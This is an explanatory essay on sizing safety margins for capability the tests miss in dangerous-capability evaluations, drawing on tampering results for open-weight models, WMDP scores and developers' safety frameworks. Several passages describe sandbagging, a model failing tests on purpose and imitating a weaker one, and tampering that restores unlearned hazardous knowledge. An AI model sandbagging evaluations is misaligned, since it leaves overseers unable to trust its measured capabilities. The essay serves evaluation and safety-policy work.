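# Setting Safety Margins for Unelicited AI Capability from Tampering Results on Open-Weight Models

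## Why a test score is only a lower bound on capability

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and private evaluators run their own. The results depend a good deal on the testing method. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. The model then scored 24% on a multiple-choice biology test under plain questioning and 71% under the strongest of their attacks on its internal workings. No fine-tuning run (brief extra training on a few examples) in the study went beyond 16 steps.

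Guessing gives 25% on that test, so an evaluator who stopped at the first score would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. To guard against such errors, some evaluators and developers add a safety margin, an allowance for ability that the tests failed to bring out. They either raise the measured score or lower the score that triggers precautions. Deciding how big the margin should be requires first knowing what a test score can establish.

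### What a failed test shows

If a model exploits a software flaw during an evaluation, it can exploit flaws of that kind, and no later result changes that. When a model fails, the evaluator learns only that it failed with that particular prompt, set of tools and time limit. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can therefore give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a model is performing as well as it could.

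The argument fits in one line. Let M be all the methods that a capable and motivated person could plausibly use to get performance out of a model: prompts, tools, extra computation, further training. Let T be the methods the evaluator actually tried. The evaluator reports the best score found in T, and since T is only a part of M,

best score over T ≤ best score over M.

Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability elicitation, and the difference between the model's best test score and its actual capability is the elicitation gap. Trying another method can shrink the gap by raising the best score, but it can't widen the gap. Evaluators never observe the model's actual capability, so they can't say how much of the gap remains. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's score reflects its own prompts, software and fine-tuning budget,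 so an outsider with better prompts and software and a larger budget can exceed it.

A model's true score on a test is a lower bound on its capability, but its measured score may not be. On a test of a few hundred questions, luck can push the measured score a few points above the true one, and picking the best of many noisy attempts adds to the error. The bound also applies only to capability on that test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks do not come from a standardized question set, so a model may do better or worse on them.

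How much M should include depends on the risk. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what human attackers could elicit, and in principle they succeed if they search better than the attackers do. That limit doesn't apply when the risk is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester found.

### Four causes of a low score

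Refusal is the simplest reason a test score can understate capability. Companies train their public models to decline many requests about weapons or hacking, and a refusal earns nothing on an open-ended test, even if the model knows the answer. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts built to get around refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers Astra the more capable model (Fortune, 2026), but someone who judged hacking ability from those transcripts could easily rank it below Sol.

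A model can also give wrong answers, without refusing, because training has suppressed its knowledge. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether that knowledge is gone or just unused. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method and tested it in two ways. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers off the model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answer to a sample question still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. Neither check changed the model's weights, so neither could rule out that a little fine-tuning would bring the answers back.

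A test can also understate a model's capability if the prompting or tools are weak. Barnett and Thiergart cite OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several.

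That example is old, but the problem remains. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, varied the amount of computation it allowed models. It measured the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI treats a score that is still climbing when the budget runs out as a lower bound. Extra computation does not help everywhere, since every model levelled off within its usual budget on a health benchmark. But newer models gained more from extra computation than older ones, so a fixed budget can hide more ability as models improve.

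Readers of published results often cannot tell how hard the testers tried. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, but *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic evaluations, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on these models disclose whether that ability was on.

The last cause is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. A model might recognize a hacking test as a test and fail it on purpose, and researchers have trained models to do this in experiments. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a limit on detecting this behaviour. Evaluators can judge a model only by differences between replies that they can perceive. If a stronger model knows how a weaker one would answer, it can give exactly those answers, and evaluators cannot tell the two apart from the transcript. Any argument from behaviour alone that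 a model lacks an ability therefore assumes that the model cooperated. The proof assumes perfect imitation and leaves open whether a real model could achieve it.

### Access to the model

These causes have different remedies, and which ones an evaluator can try depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator read or change the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) or its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box tier between these two, which includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. The two-way division counts fine-tuning as white-box, along with anything else that alters weights.

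An evaluator can avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The evaluator can do this through an ordinary black-box interface, but such a model does not always exist already. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer may teach refusal together with everything else, and must then build a helpful-only model specially. Removing refusals does not by itself improve poor tools or restore unlearned knowledge.

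In fine-tuning, the evaluator shows the model examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Each adjustment is called a step. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. For example, a weight table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can learn two thin tables, one with 8 columns and one with 8 rows, and multiply them to get the correction. That leaves only 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% of the total, which is why people can fine-tune large models on modest hardware.

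An evaluator can change a model's activations without changing its weights, for instance by adding a fixed pattern of numbers at one layer while the model is running. The effect disappears when the intervention stops. Tampering means changing either weights or activations to bring out behaviour or knowledge that prompting does not.

### WMDP

Much of the public evidence on tampering uses one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose biology part supplied the 24% and 71% above. As published, *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical security. Specialists wrote the questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it, so a question might cover a precursor or component of something hazardous. This mild wording helps keep refusals rare. Bowen and colleagues found that leading models almost never refuse the multiple-choice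 chemistry questions, so refusal hardly lowers those scores.

Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 71% corresponds to knowing about 61% of the answers, and a score of 24% corresponds to knowing none.

That calculation assumes blind guessing, but a model can pick up clues from the answer options. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so a model that always picked it would score 17 points above chance without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models shown the options without the questions all chose correctly on the same 405 items, nearly a third of the biology set.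 Test-taking habits could therefore explain part of a rise from 25% to 40% after fine-tuning, but a rise to 71% is much harder to explain this way.

Li and colleagues are cautious about high scores, since a model may know facts without being able to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. They are more confident about low scores, which they take as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge. That inference seems reasonable for a model that hasn't undergone unlearning, but it was wrong for the unlearned Llama.

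### From scores to decisions

A hidden shortfall matters most when a decision depends on the score. Several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger precautions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for such risks, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In August 2026 the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet them. Acting when a level cannot be ruled out is sensible if test scores are lower bounds, because precautions can begin before a test has demonstrated the full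 ability.

Most tests also need a numerical cut-off, and a few points can then decide whether a model passes. Bowen and colleagues give an example using the chemistry part of WMDP, on which OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70 to 75%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. If 60% is unacceptably high, the two OpenAI models fail and the other two pass, and might even be safe to release with open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four pass. But the scores came from public versions of the models, and if the test missed five points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability, its true score would be 60%. Bowen and colleagues advise treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins, but they don't say how large the margins should be.

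### Who can tamper with what

A developer can fine-tune its own model freely, but outside evaluators usually cannot do the same with closed models, whose weights stay on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues find that companies often restrict evaluators to black-box access, sometimes for less than a week. Companies do this because a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack, leaked fine-tuning data could help attackers, detailed outputs can reveal trade secrets such as a model's size, and staff time is short. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards could probably address most of these problems.

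For now, access to models for testing depends largely on the developer's consent, and it varies. AISI's *Incident Report* on a 2026 cyber evaluation mentions that the institute tests models with some safety filters disabled, which is access the public doesn't get. In September 2026, however, ITPro relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release.

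Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and tamper with them without permission. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand tampering, describes tampering as increasingly accessible because of low-compute methods like LoRA. It places the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones.

This difference in access suggests a way to quantify the safety margin. On an open-weight model, anyone can measure the tampering gap, which is the best test score after tampering minus the best score from black-box methods. For the unlearned Llama, the gap was 33 points, because the best prompt-based attack raised the score from 24% to 38% and tampering raised it to 71%. The proposal is to use gaps measured on open-weight models as the allowance for unelicited ability in closed frontier models, where an outside evaluator often has only the black-box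 score.

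## Two ways to apply a margin: raising the score or lowering the threshold

Let s be a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, T the capability threshold written as a score on the same test, and m the safety margin in points. With no margin, the developer applies stronger precautions when s ≥ T. An evaluator who thinks the test missed some ability can raise the score and act when

s + m ≥ T,

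or leave the score alone and lower the threshold, acting when

s ≥ T − m.

Subtracting m from both sides of the first line gives the second, so the two rules are equivalent when the margin is a fixed number of points. Suppose a model scores 48, the threshold is 60 and the margin is 15. Raising the score gives 63, which is above 60, and lowering the threshold gives 45, which is below 48. Precautions apply either way, though the raw score would not have triggered them. The lowered threshold is an alert threshold, a score that triggers closer study or early precautions before a model reaches the capability threshold itself.

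Both versions take T as given, so a margin for missed ability can correct s but can't correct a T set in the wrong place. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies first decide how much risk they would accept and use that to help set capability thresholds. They would still base most decisions on capability, because capability is easier to evaluate reliably than risk.

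### Where the two rules differ

An evaluator who raises the score can choose the margin m to suit the quality of the test. Suppose one team spent weeks fine-tuning a helpful-only model, while another had three days of black-box access. The first might add 5 points and the second 20. If both measured 48, their adjusted scores would be 53 and 68, and only the second would cross the threshold of 60. A fixed alert threshold of 45 would flag both results despite the difference in testing. It could also let a model pass because it was tested poorly. If the second team had used worse prompts and measured 40, the model would have passed, whereas adding 20 points would still have brought the score to 60.

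A lowered threshold has the advantage that the developer can publish it before anyone runs the test, so outsiders who later see the score can check whether the developer kept to it. An evaluator who chooses m after seeing s can more easily reach a convenient answer. With a score of 48, for example, a margin of 11 clears the model and a margin of 12 does not. A schedule published in advance, with one margin for each level of access and effort, would keep most of both advantages. It would work only if evaluators also disclosed their access and effort, which they often don't.

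Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes a safety margin, which engineers add, from a safety factor, by which they multiply. A percentage works as a factor, so raising a score by 25% and lowering the threshold by 25% can give different results. With a threshold of 60, a score of 46 rises to 57.5 and stays below the threshold, but lowering the threshold to 45 puts the same score above it. To match a factor of 1.25 on the score, the developer has to divide the threshold by 1.25, which lowers it by 20%, to 48. A factor also adds nothing to a score of zero, which a model can get simply by refusing.

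Percentage scores also stop at 100, so a margin of 15 turns a score of 92 into an impossible 107. The developer can avoid this by shrinking the margin near the top, for example by adding 30% of the distance between the score and 100. A score of 45 then gains 16.5 points and crosses the threshold of 60. But lowering the threshold by 30% of its own distance to 100 gives an alert threshold of 48, and a score of 45 falls below it. The correct alert threshold is about 43, the score that the adjustment raises to 60. Whenever the margin varies with the score, the developer has to work backward from T in this way.

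When a test consists of a few long tasks, the margin can go into the definition of a pass. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest lowering either the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model must pass. They point to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed at a 10% success rate. A model with that success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, which may be enough for a patient attacker.

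### Margins stated in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a biology test may represent very different gains in ability. Davidson and colleagues propose a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve a model as much as a given technique does. To calculate it, they add the technique, such as a web browser, a better prompt or fine-tuning, to a model trained with computation C and record the new score. They then estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

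In one of their examples, 200 times more training computation raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the program that checks candidate solutions raised it by 8 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, that 8-point improvement is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

The same line converts a margin in computation back into points. It rises 8.7 points for every tenfold increase in computation, so a fivefold margin is worth about 6 points on this benchmark and a twentyfold margin about 11. Developers using such a margin would apply precautions to a model if they expected a similar model trained with five or twenty times the computation to cross the threshold. Those multiples are realistic, since most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5 and some exceeded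 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

The unit is unreliable where extra training barely helps, because C′ becomes enormous even if the technique adds only a few points. One of the straight-line estimates was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these figures look implausibly high. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, which tend to feature the benchmarks where a technique did well. Computation is also a poor measure for tasks that a model cannot attempt without tools, such as browsing the web.

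Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, extended the survey and came to doubt its unit of measurement. Asking a model to reason step by step produced gains above 9 on many benchmarks in the original research, but only about 1.5 on several tasks in later data. They tentatively recommend forecasting raw performance instead. That seems right for safety margins too, since the decision usually depends on a test score, and converting the score to computation and back adds two uncertain steps.

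### Acting when a test cannot rule out danger

A developer can also apply precautions unless its evidence rules out that a model has reached the capability threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger protections both for models that reached the threshold and for models that the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 before determining whether it needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests found low capability. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

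A weak test leads to more caution under this approach, because it rules out less, whereas under the margin rules it leads to less caution unless someone enlarges m. The caution proved justified with Astra, because by September 1, 2026, OpenAI had concluded from further tests that the model did reach the "Critical" cyber level.

This approach still needs a margin. Test scores are only lower bounds, so a developer that took "cannot rule out" literally would apply its strictest precautions to every model. In practice, someone decides how far below the threshold a model must score to avoid those precautions, and that distance is again m. If the developer doesn't publish the number, outsiders cannot check it.

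### Missed dangers and false alarms

A larger margin catches more dangerous models and also restricts more harmless ones. Suppose a regulator looks back at 100 models, 20 of which had the dangerous ability. The threshold was 60, and the tests sometimes understated ability but never overstated it. With these invented numbers, different margins would have given the following results.

| Margin | Alert threshold | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
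|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 45 | 2 | 18 |
| 25 | 35 | 0 | 40 |

If a missed danger is no worse than a false alarm, the best choice is no margin, with 12 errors in total. If a miss is ten times worse, a margin of 15 is slightly better than a margin of 25, with a weighted total of 38 (2 × 10 + 18) against 40. If it is fifty times worse, 25 is clearly best. The right margin therefore depends on how far tests underestimate capability and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Tampering experiments can provide evidence about the underestimate, but how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a value judgment.

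People who work on these policies weigh the two errors differently. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call for "adequate margins of safety" and for erring on the side of caution when data are limited. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), aims for about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would carry out. It considers more than that probably too conservative, but says the right amount of effort is still an open question. DeepMind's reasoning would also limit m to gains that attackers could plausibly get.

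False alarms do harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it warned users that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Astra was not a false alarm by the company's account, but the same restrictions on a harmless model would hinder defenders just as much.

### Safety factors in engineering

Engineers have dealt with this trade-off for much longer. If they use a safety factor of 2 for a bridge, they design it to hold twice the greatest load they expect. According to Hansson, the reserve covers heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, errors in the theory of how the structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human mistakes. Engineers can often measure how loads and materials vary, but they can rarely put a probability on an error in their theory, which is one reason they still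 use safety factors alongside statistical methods.

*Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) compares this practice with toxicology, where regulators divide a dose that was harmless to animals by a safety factor, usually 100. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces that number to two American toxicologists in 1954 and says it is now often explained as 10 for differences between animals and humans times 10 for differences among humans. Che and colleagues cite the 2006 comparison to support tampering tests, arguing that evaluators should stress models at least as much as they will be stressed in use.

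Structural engineers often apply factors to both sides of the comparison. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* describes a simplified rule in which a design is acceptable if the load times one factor is no greater than the strength divided by another. An AI developer could likewise multiply the score by one factor and divide the threshold by another. If both factors are 1.2, a score of 48 becomes 57.6 and a threshold of 60 becomes 50, so precautions apply. Neither correction would have been enough alone, since 57.6 is below 60 and 48 is below 50.

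A factor is a guess unless evidence supports it. Engineers typically start from measured distributions, using for example a load that 95% of loads stay below and a strength that 95% of samples exceed. They can then choose factors that make structures as reliable as required. *Safety Factors IEC 61400 1 ed 4 background document*, written for a wind-turbine standard, describes this calibration and allows different factors where better information about a site reduces uncertainty. Other factors come from long use and are adjusted after failures or new research. Clausen and Cantwell note that the original reasons for them are sometimes lost.

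A customary safety factor can be too small. Clausen and Cantwell imagine a chemical for which rat studies give a harmless dose of 4 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by the customary factor of 10 gives 0.4 mg as the safe dose for humans. But suppose the data on rats, and on how much more sensitive humans are, put the highest harmless human dose between roughly 0.15 and 33 mg, at 90% confidence. The safe dose could then be well below 0.4 mg, so the data don't support calling 0.4 mg safe.

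AI developers have neither a long record of use nor much data on how far their tests fall short. Fine-tuning open-weight models is the nearest equivalent to loading test beams until they break. Large shortfalls matter more than the average one, because people who want to misuse a model will look for whatever the test missed. Large shortfalls are also the hardest to estimate. Hansson points out that two statistical distributions can fit the same measurements of a material and still differ greatly at the extremes.

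### Missed ability, future gains and noise

Even a well-supported margin can be misapplied if nobody has decided what it should cover. It may cover ability that today's test missed, gains people will get out of the model before the next test, or statistical noise in the score.

Noise is the easiest to calculate. For a score of 48% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so an allowance of two standard errors is 7 points. Four times as many questions would halve that allowance, but only better elicitation can reduce the amount of ability the test misses.

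Davidson and colleagues propose their buffer mainly to cover future gains, and the allowance for these depends on the time until the next test. Lifland and colleagues estimate very roughly, from techniques published between 2020 and 2023, that compute-equivalent gains grow tenfold a year. That is a factor of about 3 over six months, or about 4 points on the mathematics benchmark above. A company that serves a model from its own computers can retest it, monitor its use and restrict access, so it needs a smaller allowance. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so its margin would have to cover gains for as long as people use it.

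Suppose a developer allows 15 points for missed ability, 4 for future gains and 7 for noise, then lowers the alert threshold by the total of 26, from 60 to 34. Some of those points may be counted twice. If the 15 came from fine-tuning experiments and the forecast of future gains also assumes better fine-tuning, the two allowances partly overlap. If the 15 was the largest of several noisy measurements, it already includes some noise.

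Lifland and colleagues use a formula to discount overlapping gains. They sort the gains from largest to smallest and raise each one after the first to a smaller power:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × …

Gains of 100, 10 and 10 would multiply to 10,000, but the formula gives about 900. The paper calls the constant 0.6 arbitrary and says values from 0.3 to 0.8 seem defensible. Across that range, the estimated yearly growth runs from 4-fold to 40-fold.

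The threshold may already include a margin. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) distinguishes two margins for a reactor, one between its predicted performance and the regulatory limit and another between that limit and failure. Regulators set the limit conservatively, and operators then compare it with conservative predictions. If an AI developer set its threshold at 60 because it believed danger began at 75, an alert threshold of 34 leaves a margin of 41 points, although the developer meant to allow 26.

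## Margins in developers' safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

AI developers publish their capability thresholds, and what they will do when a model approaches one, in documents usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic released its first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve that had done so by December 2025. Of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, only Anthropic has stated a numerical safety margin in its framework, and it withdrew the number after thirteen months.

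### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy stated the margin in effective compute, which counts both extra training computation and better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold rise. It wanted the tests to trigger a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. This amounts to lowering the threshold by a distance measured in compute instead of points.

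The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests because a model can keep improving until the next test. A model that narrowly avoids triggering the alarm is a factor of six in effective compute short of danger. If its effective compute grows fourfold before the next test, the remaining factor is 6/4, or 1.5. That factor had to cover everything else, including ability the test had missed. On the mathematics benchmark that Davidson and colleagues used, the full buffer is worth about 7 points and the remaining factor about 1.5 points. Testing without one good technique from their survey could easily have used up those 1.5 points.

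Anthropic accounted for missed capabilities mainly by requiring effort to elicit them. Its 2023 policy called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, which is enough for substantial fine-tuning.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both numbers. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and the science of evaluation is not mature enough to confidently predict how large the buffer should be. Evaluators instead had to match the effort they expected from adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

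Anthropic had also found the buffer hard to apply. After the policy's first year, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold distance, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Omitting these techniques lowers scores, and without a measured distance to the threshold, nobody could tell whether the lower scores mattered. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

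The same revision lengthened the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. A longer interval allows more gains before the next assessment, by a factor of about 1.8 for the three extra months, according to Lifland and colleagues' rough estimate of yearly gains. Better testing outweighs that if the extra time lets evaluators find one technique that yields a factor of 5 and that they would otherwise have missed.

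### From a number to a judgement

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set no numerical buffer, so Anthropic had to argue that each model was far enough from danger. This requirement led Anthropic to apply precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes one of the experiments behind this decision. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic also ran other tests on helpful-only versions, so refusals were unlikely to account for much of the remaining doubt. It was also unclear how closely a good written plan corresponds to the ability to make a weapon, and neither more elicitation nor a margin for missed ability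 addresses that uncertainty.

Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned a different threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the policy at the time required Anthropic to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and to explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

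In practice the earlier model had become the alert threshold. A developer can usually tell whether a new model clearly outperforms its predecessor, even when it cannot tell how far either is from the capability threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a similar comparison for chemical and biological weapons. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, a commentary on the passage, notes that it follows a table of results for Opus 4.6 and the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic then discusses hands-on knowledge that is hard to write down, and how well proxy tasks represent dangerous real ones.

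Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has no numerical margin for missed ability. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evidence and estimate of the remaining risk. It also recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Such an argument can include an allowance for missed ability, but readers can judge the size of that allowance only if the developer states it.

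Anthropic does quantify its threshold for automated research, which it treats as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth a year. Because the threshold includes expected progress, Anthropic can act before any model shows the ability to automate research.

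*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two findings are compatible. The early determination allows for future gains but does not settle how much ability the tests of Mythos 5.2 missed. The distinction can affect what Anthropic must do, because its policy requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports when they cover a model that itself crosses the threshold.

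Anthropic has also become less sure that capabilities will improve smoothly, the assumption that had led it not to worry about the missing buffer in 2024. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. It lists among the argument's limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

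### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, an alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the company next assesses it. The framework calls the distance between the two levels a "safety buffer" but doesn't specify its size or unit. The company may base the alert on expert opinion as well as test results, so it need not be a score.

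By this definition the buffer covers future gains, as most of Anthropic's sixfold buffer did. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, used a factor of six for the interval between tests instead, aiming to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By Anthropic's reasoning, such an interval would need a buffer larger than six, and Google DeepMind never published one. It now runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version gains enough capability to undermine the original safety case.

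The company addresses missed ability within its tests, where evaluators try to use the tools, computation and other aids that people are likely to combine with the model after release. Google DeepMind says its evaluations should be conservative because other people may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than Google DeepMind puts into testing for them.

Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research. It does not expect any other group to try much harder than it does to use its models for that purpose, so it also looks at how much the models have sped up its own work. That is a sound reason for a smaller margin in AI research than in biology, where a company's testers may try less hard than a determined attacker. The reasoning fails if a model deliberately underperforms, since heavy use by the company's own engineers might not reveal an ability the model is hiding.

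In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The margin gave it time to prepare and did not immediately trigger the full precautions.

The company's response to an alert may also include updating the alert threshold, if it investigates and concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. That makes sense if the old threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company choose a new margin after seeing the score.

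Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical levels but, unlike alerts, make no allowance for error. A model at a tracked level could contribute to significant harm, though not severe harm. If an assessment finds that a model has reached neither kind of level, the company treats its risk as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause such harm. A large enough shortfall in elicitation would therefore lead the company to accept the risk of a model that had reached one of these levels.

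### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not set a separate buffer. Under the April 2025 version, evaluators are meant to approximate the full capability an attacker could elicit. They run a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolding. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because elicitation methods keep improving, and it commits to accounting for this uncertainty. In effect, it adjusts the score upward by judgement, without stating an amount or unit. Its precautionary decisions on GPT-5 and Astra are consistent with this approach.

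Under the framework, evaluators choose methods based on the access attackers would have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, evaluators should include fine-tuning, as the company did before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. If the model stays on OpenAI's servers, most attackers can only send prompts, so fine-tuning matters less unless the company lets customers fine-tune the model or somebody steals the weights.

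OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The three companies' first intervals were twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases in effective compute. Testing at shorter intervals reduces the buffer needed for growth between tests, but it doesn't help detect ability that every test misses for the same reason.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. It describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach and sets out the parts relevant to compliance with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026).

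### What the EU Code requires

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code gain a presumption of conformity. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that this means regulators assume the company complies with the corresponding articles of the AI Act. A signatory describes its general approach in a Framework and its evidence on each model in a Model Report. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

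Measure 4.1 deals with deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes it as a duty to set measurable thresholds for each risk and to explain how they guide the decision. The measure also requires a safety margin that is appropriate to the risk and allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
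- The assessment may be wrong. The Code's examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.
- Safeguards may work less well than expected because someone gets around them or turns them off.

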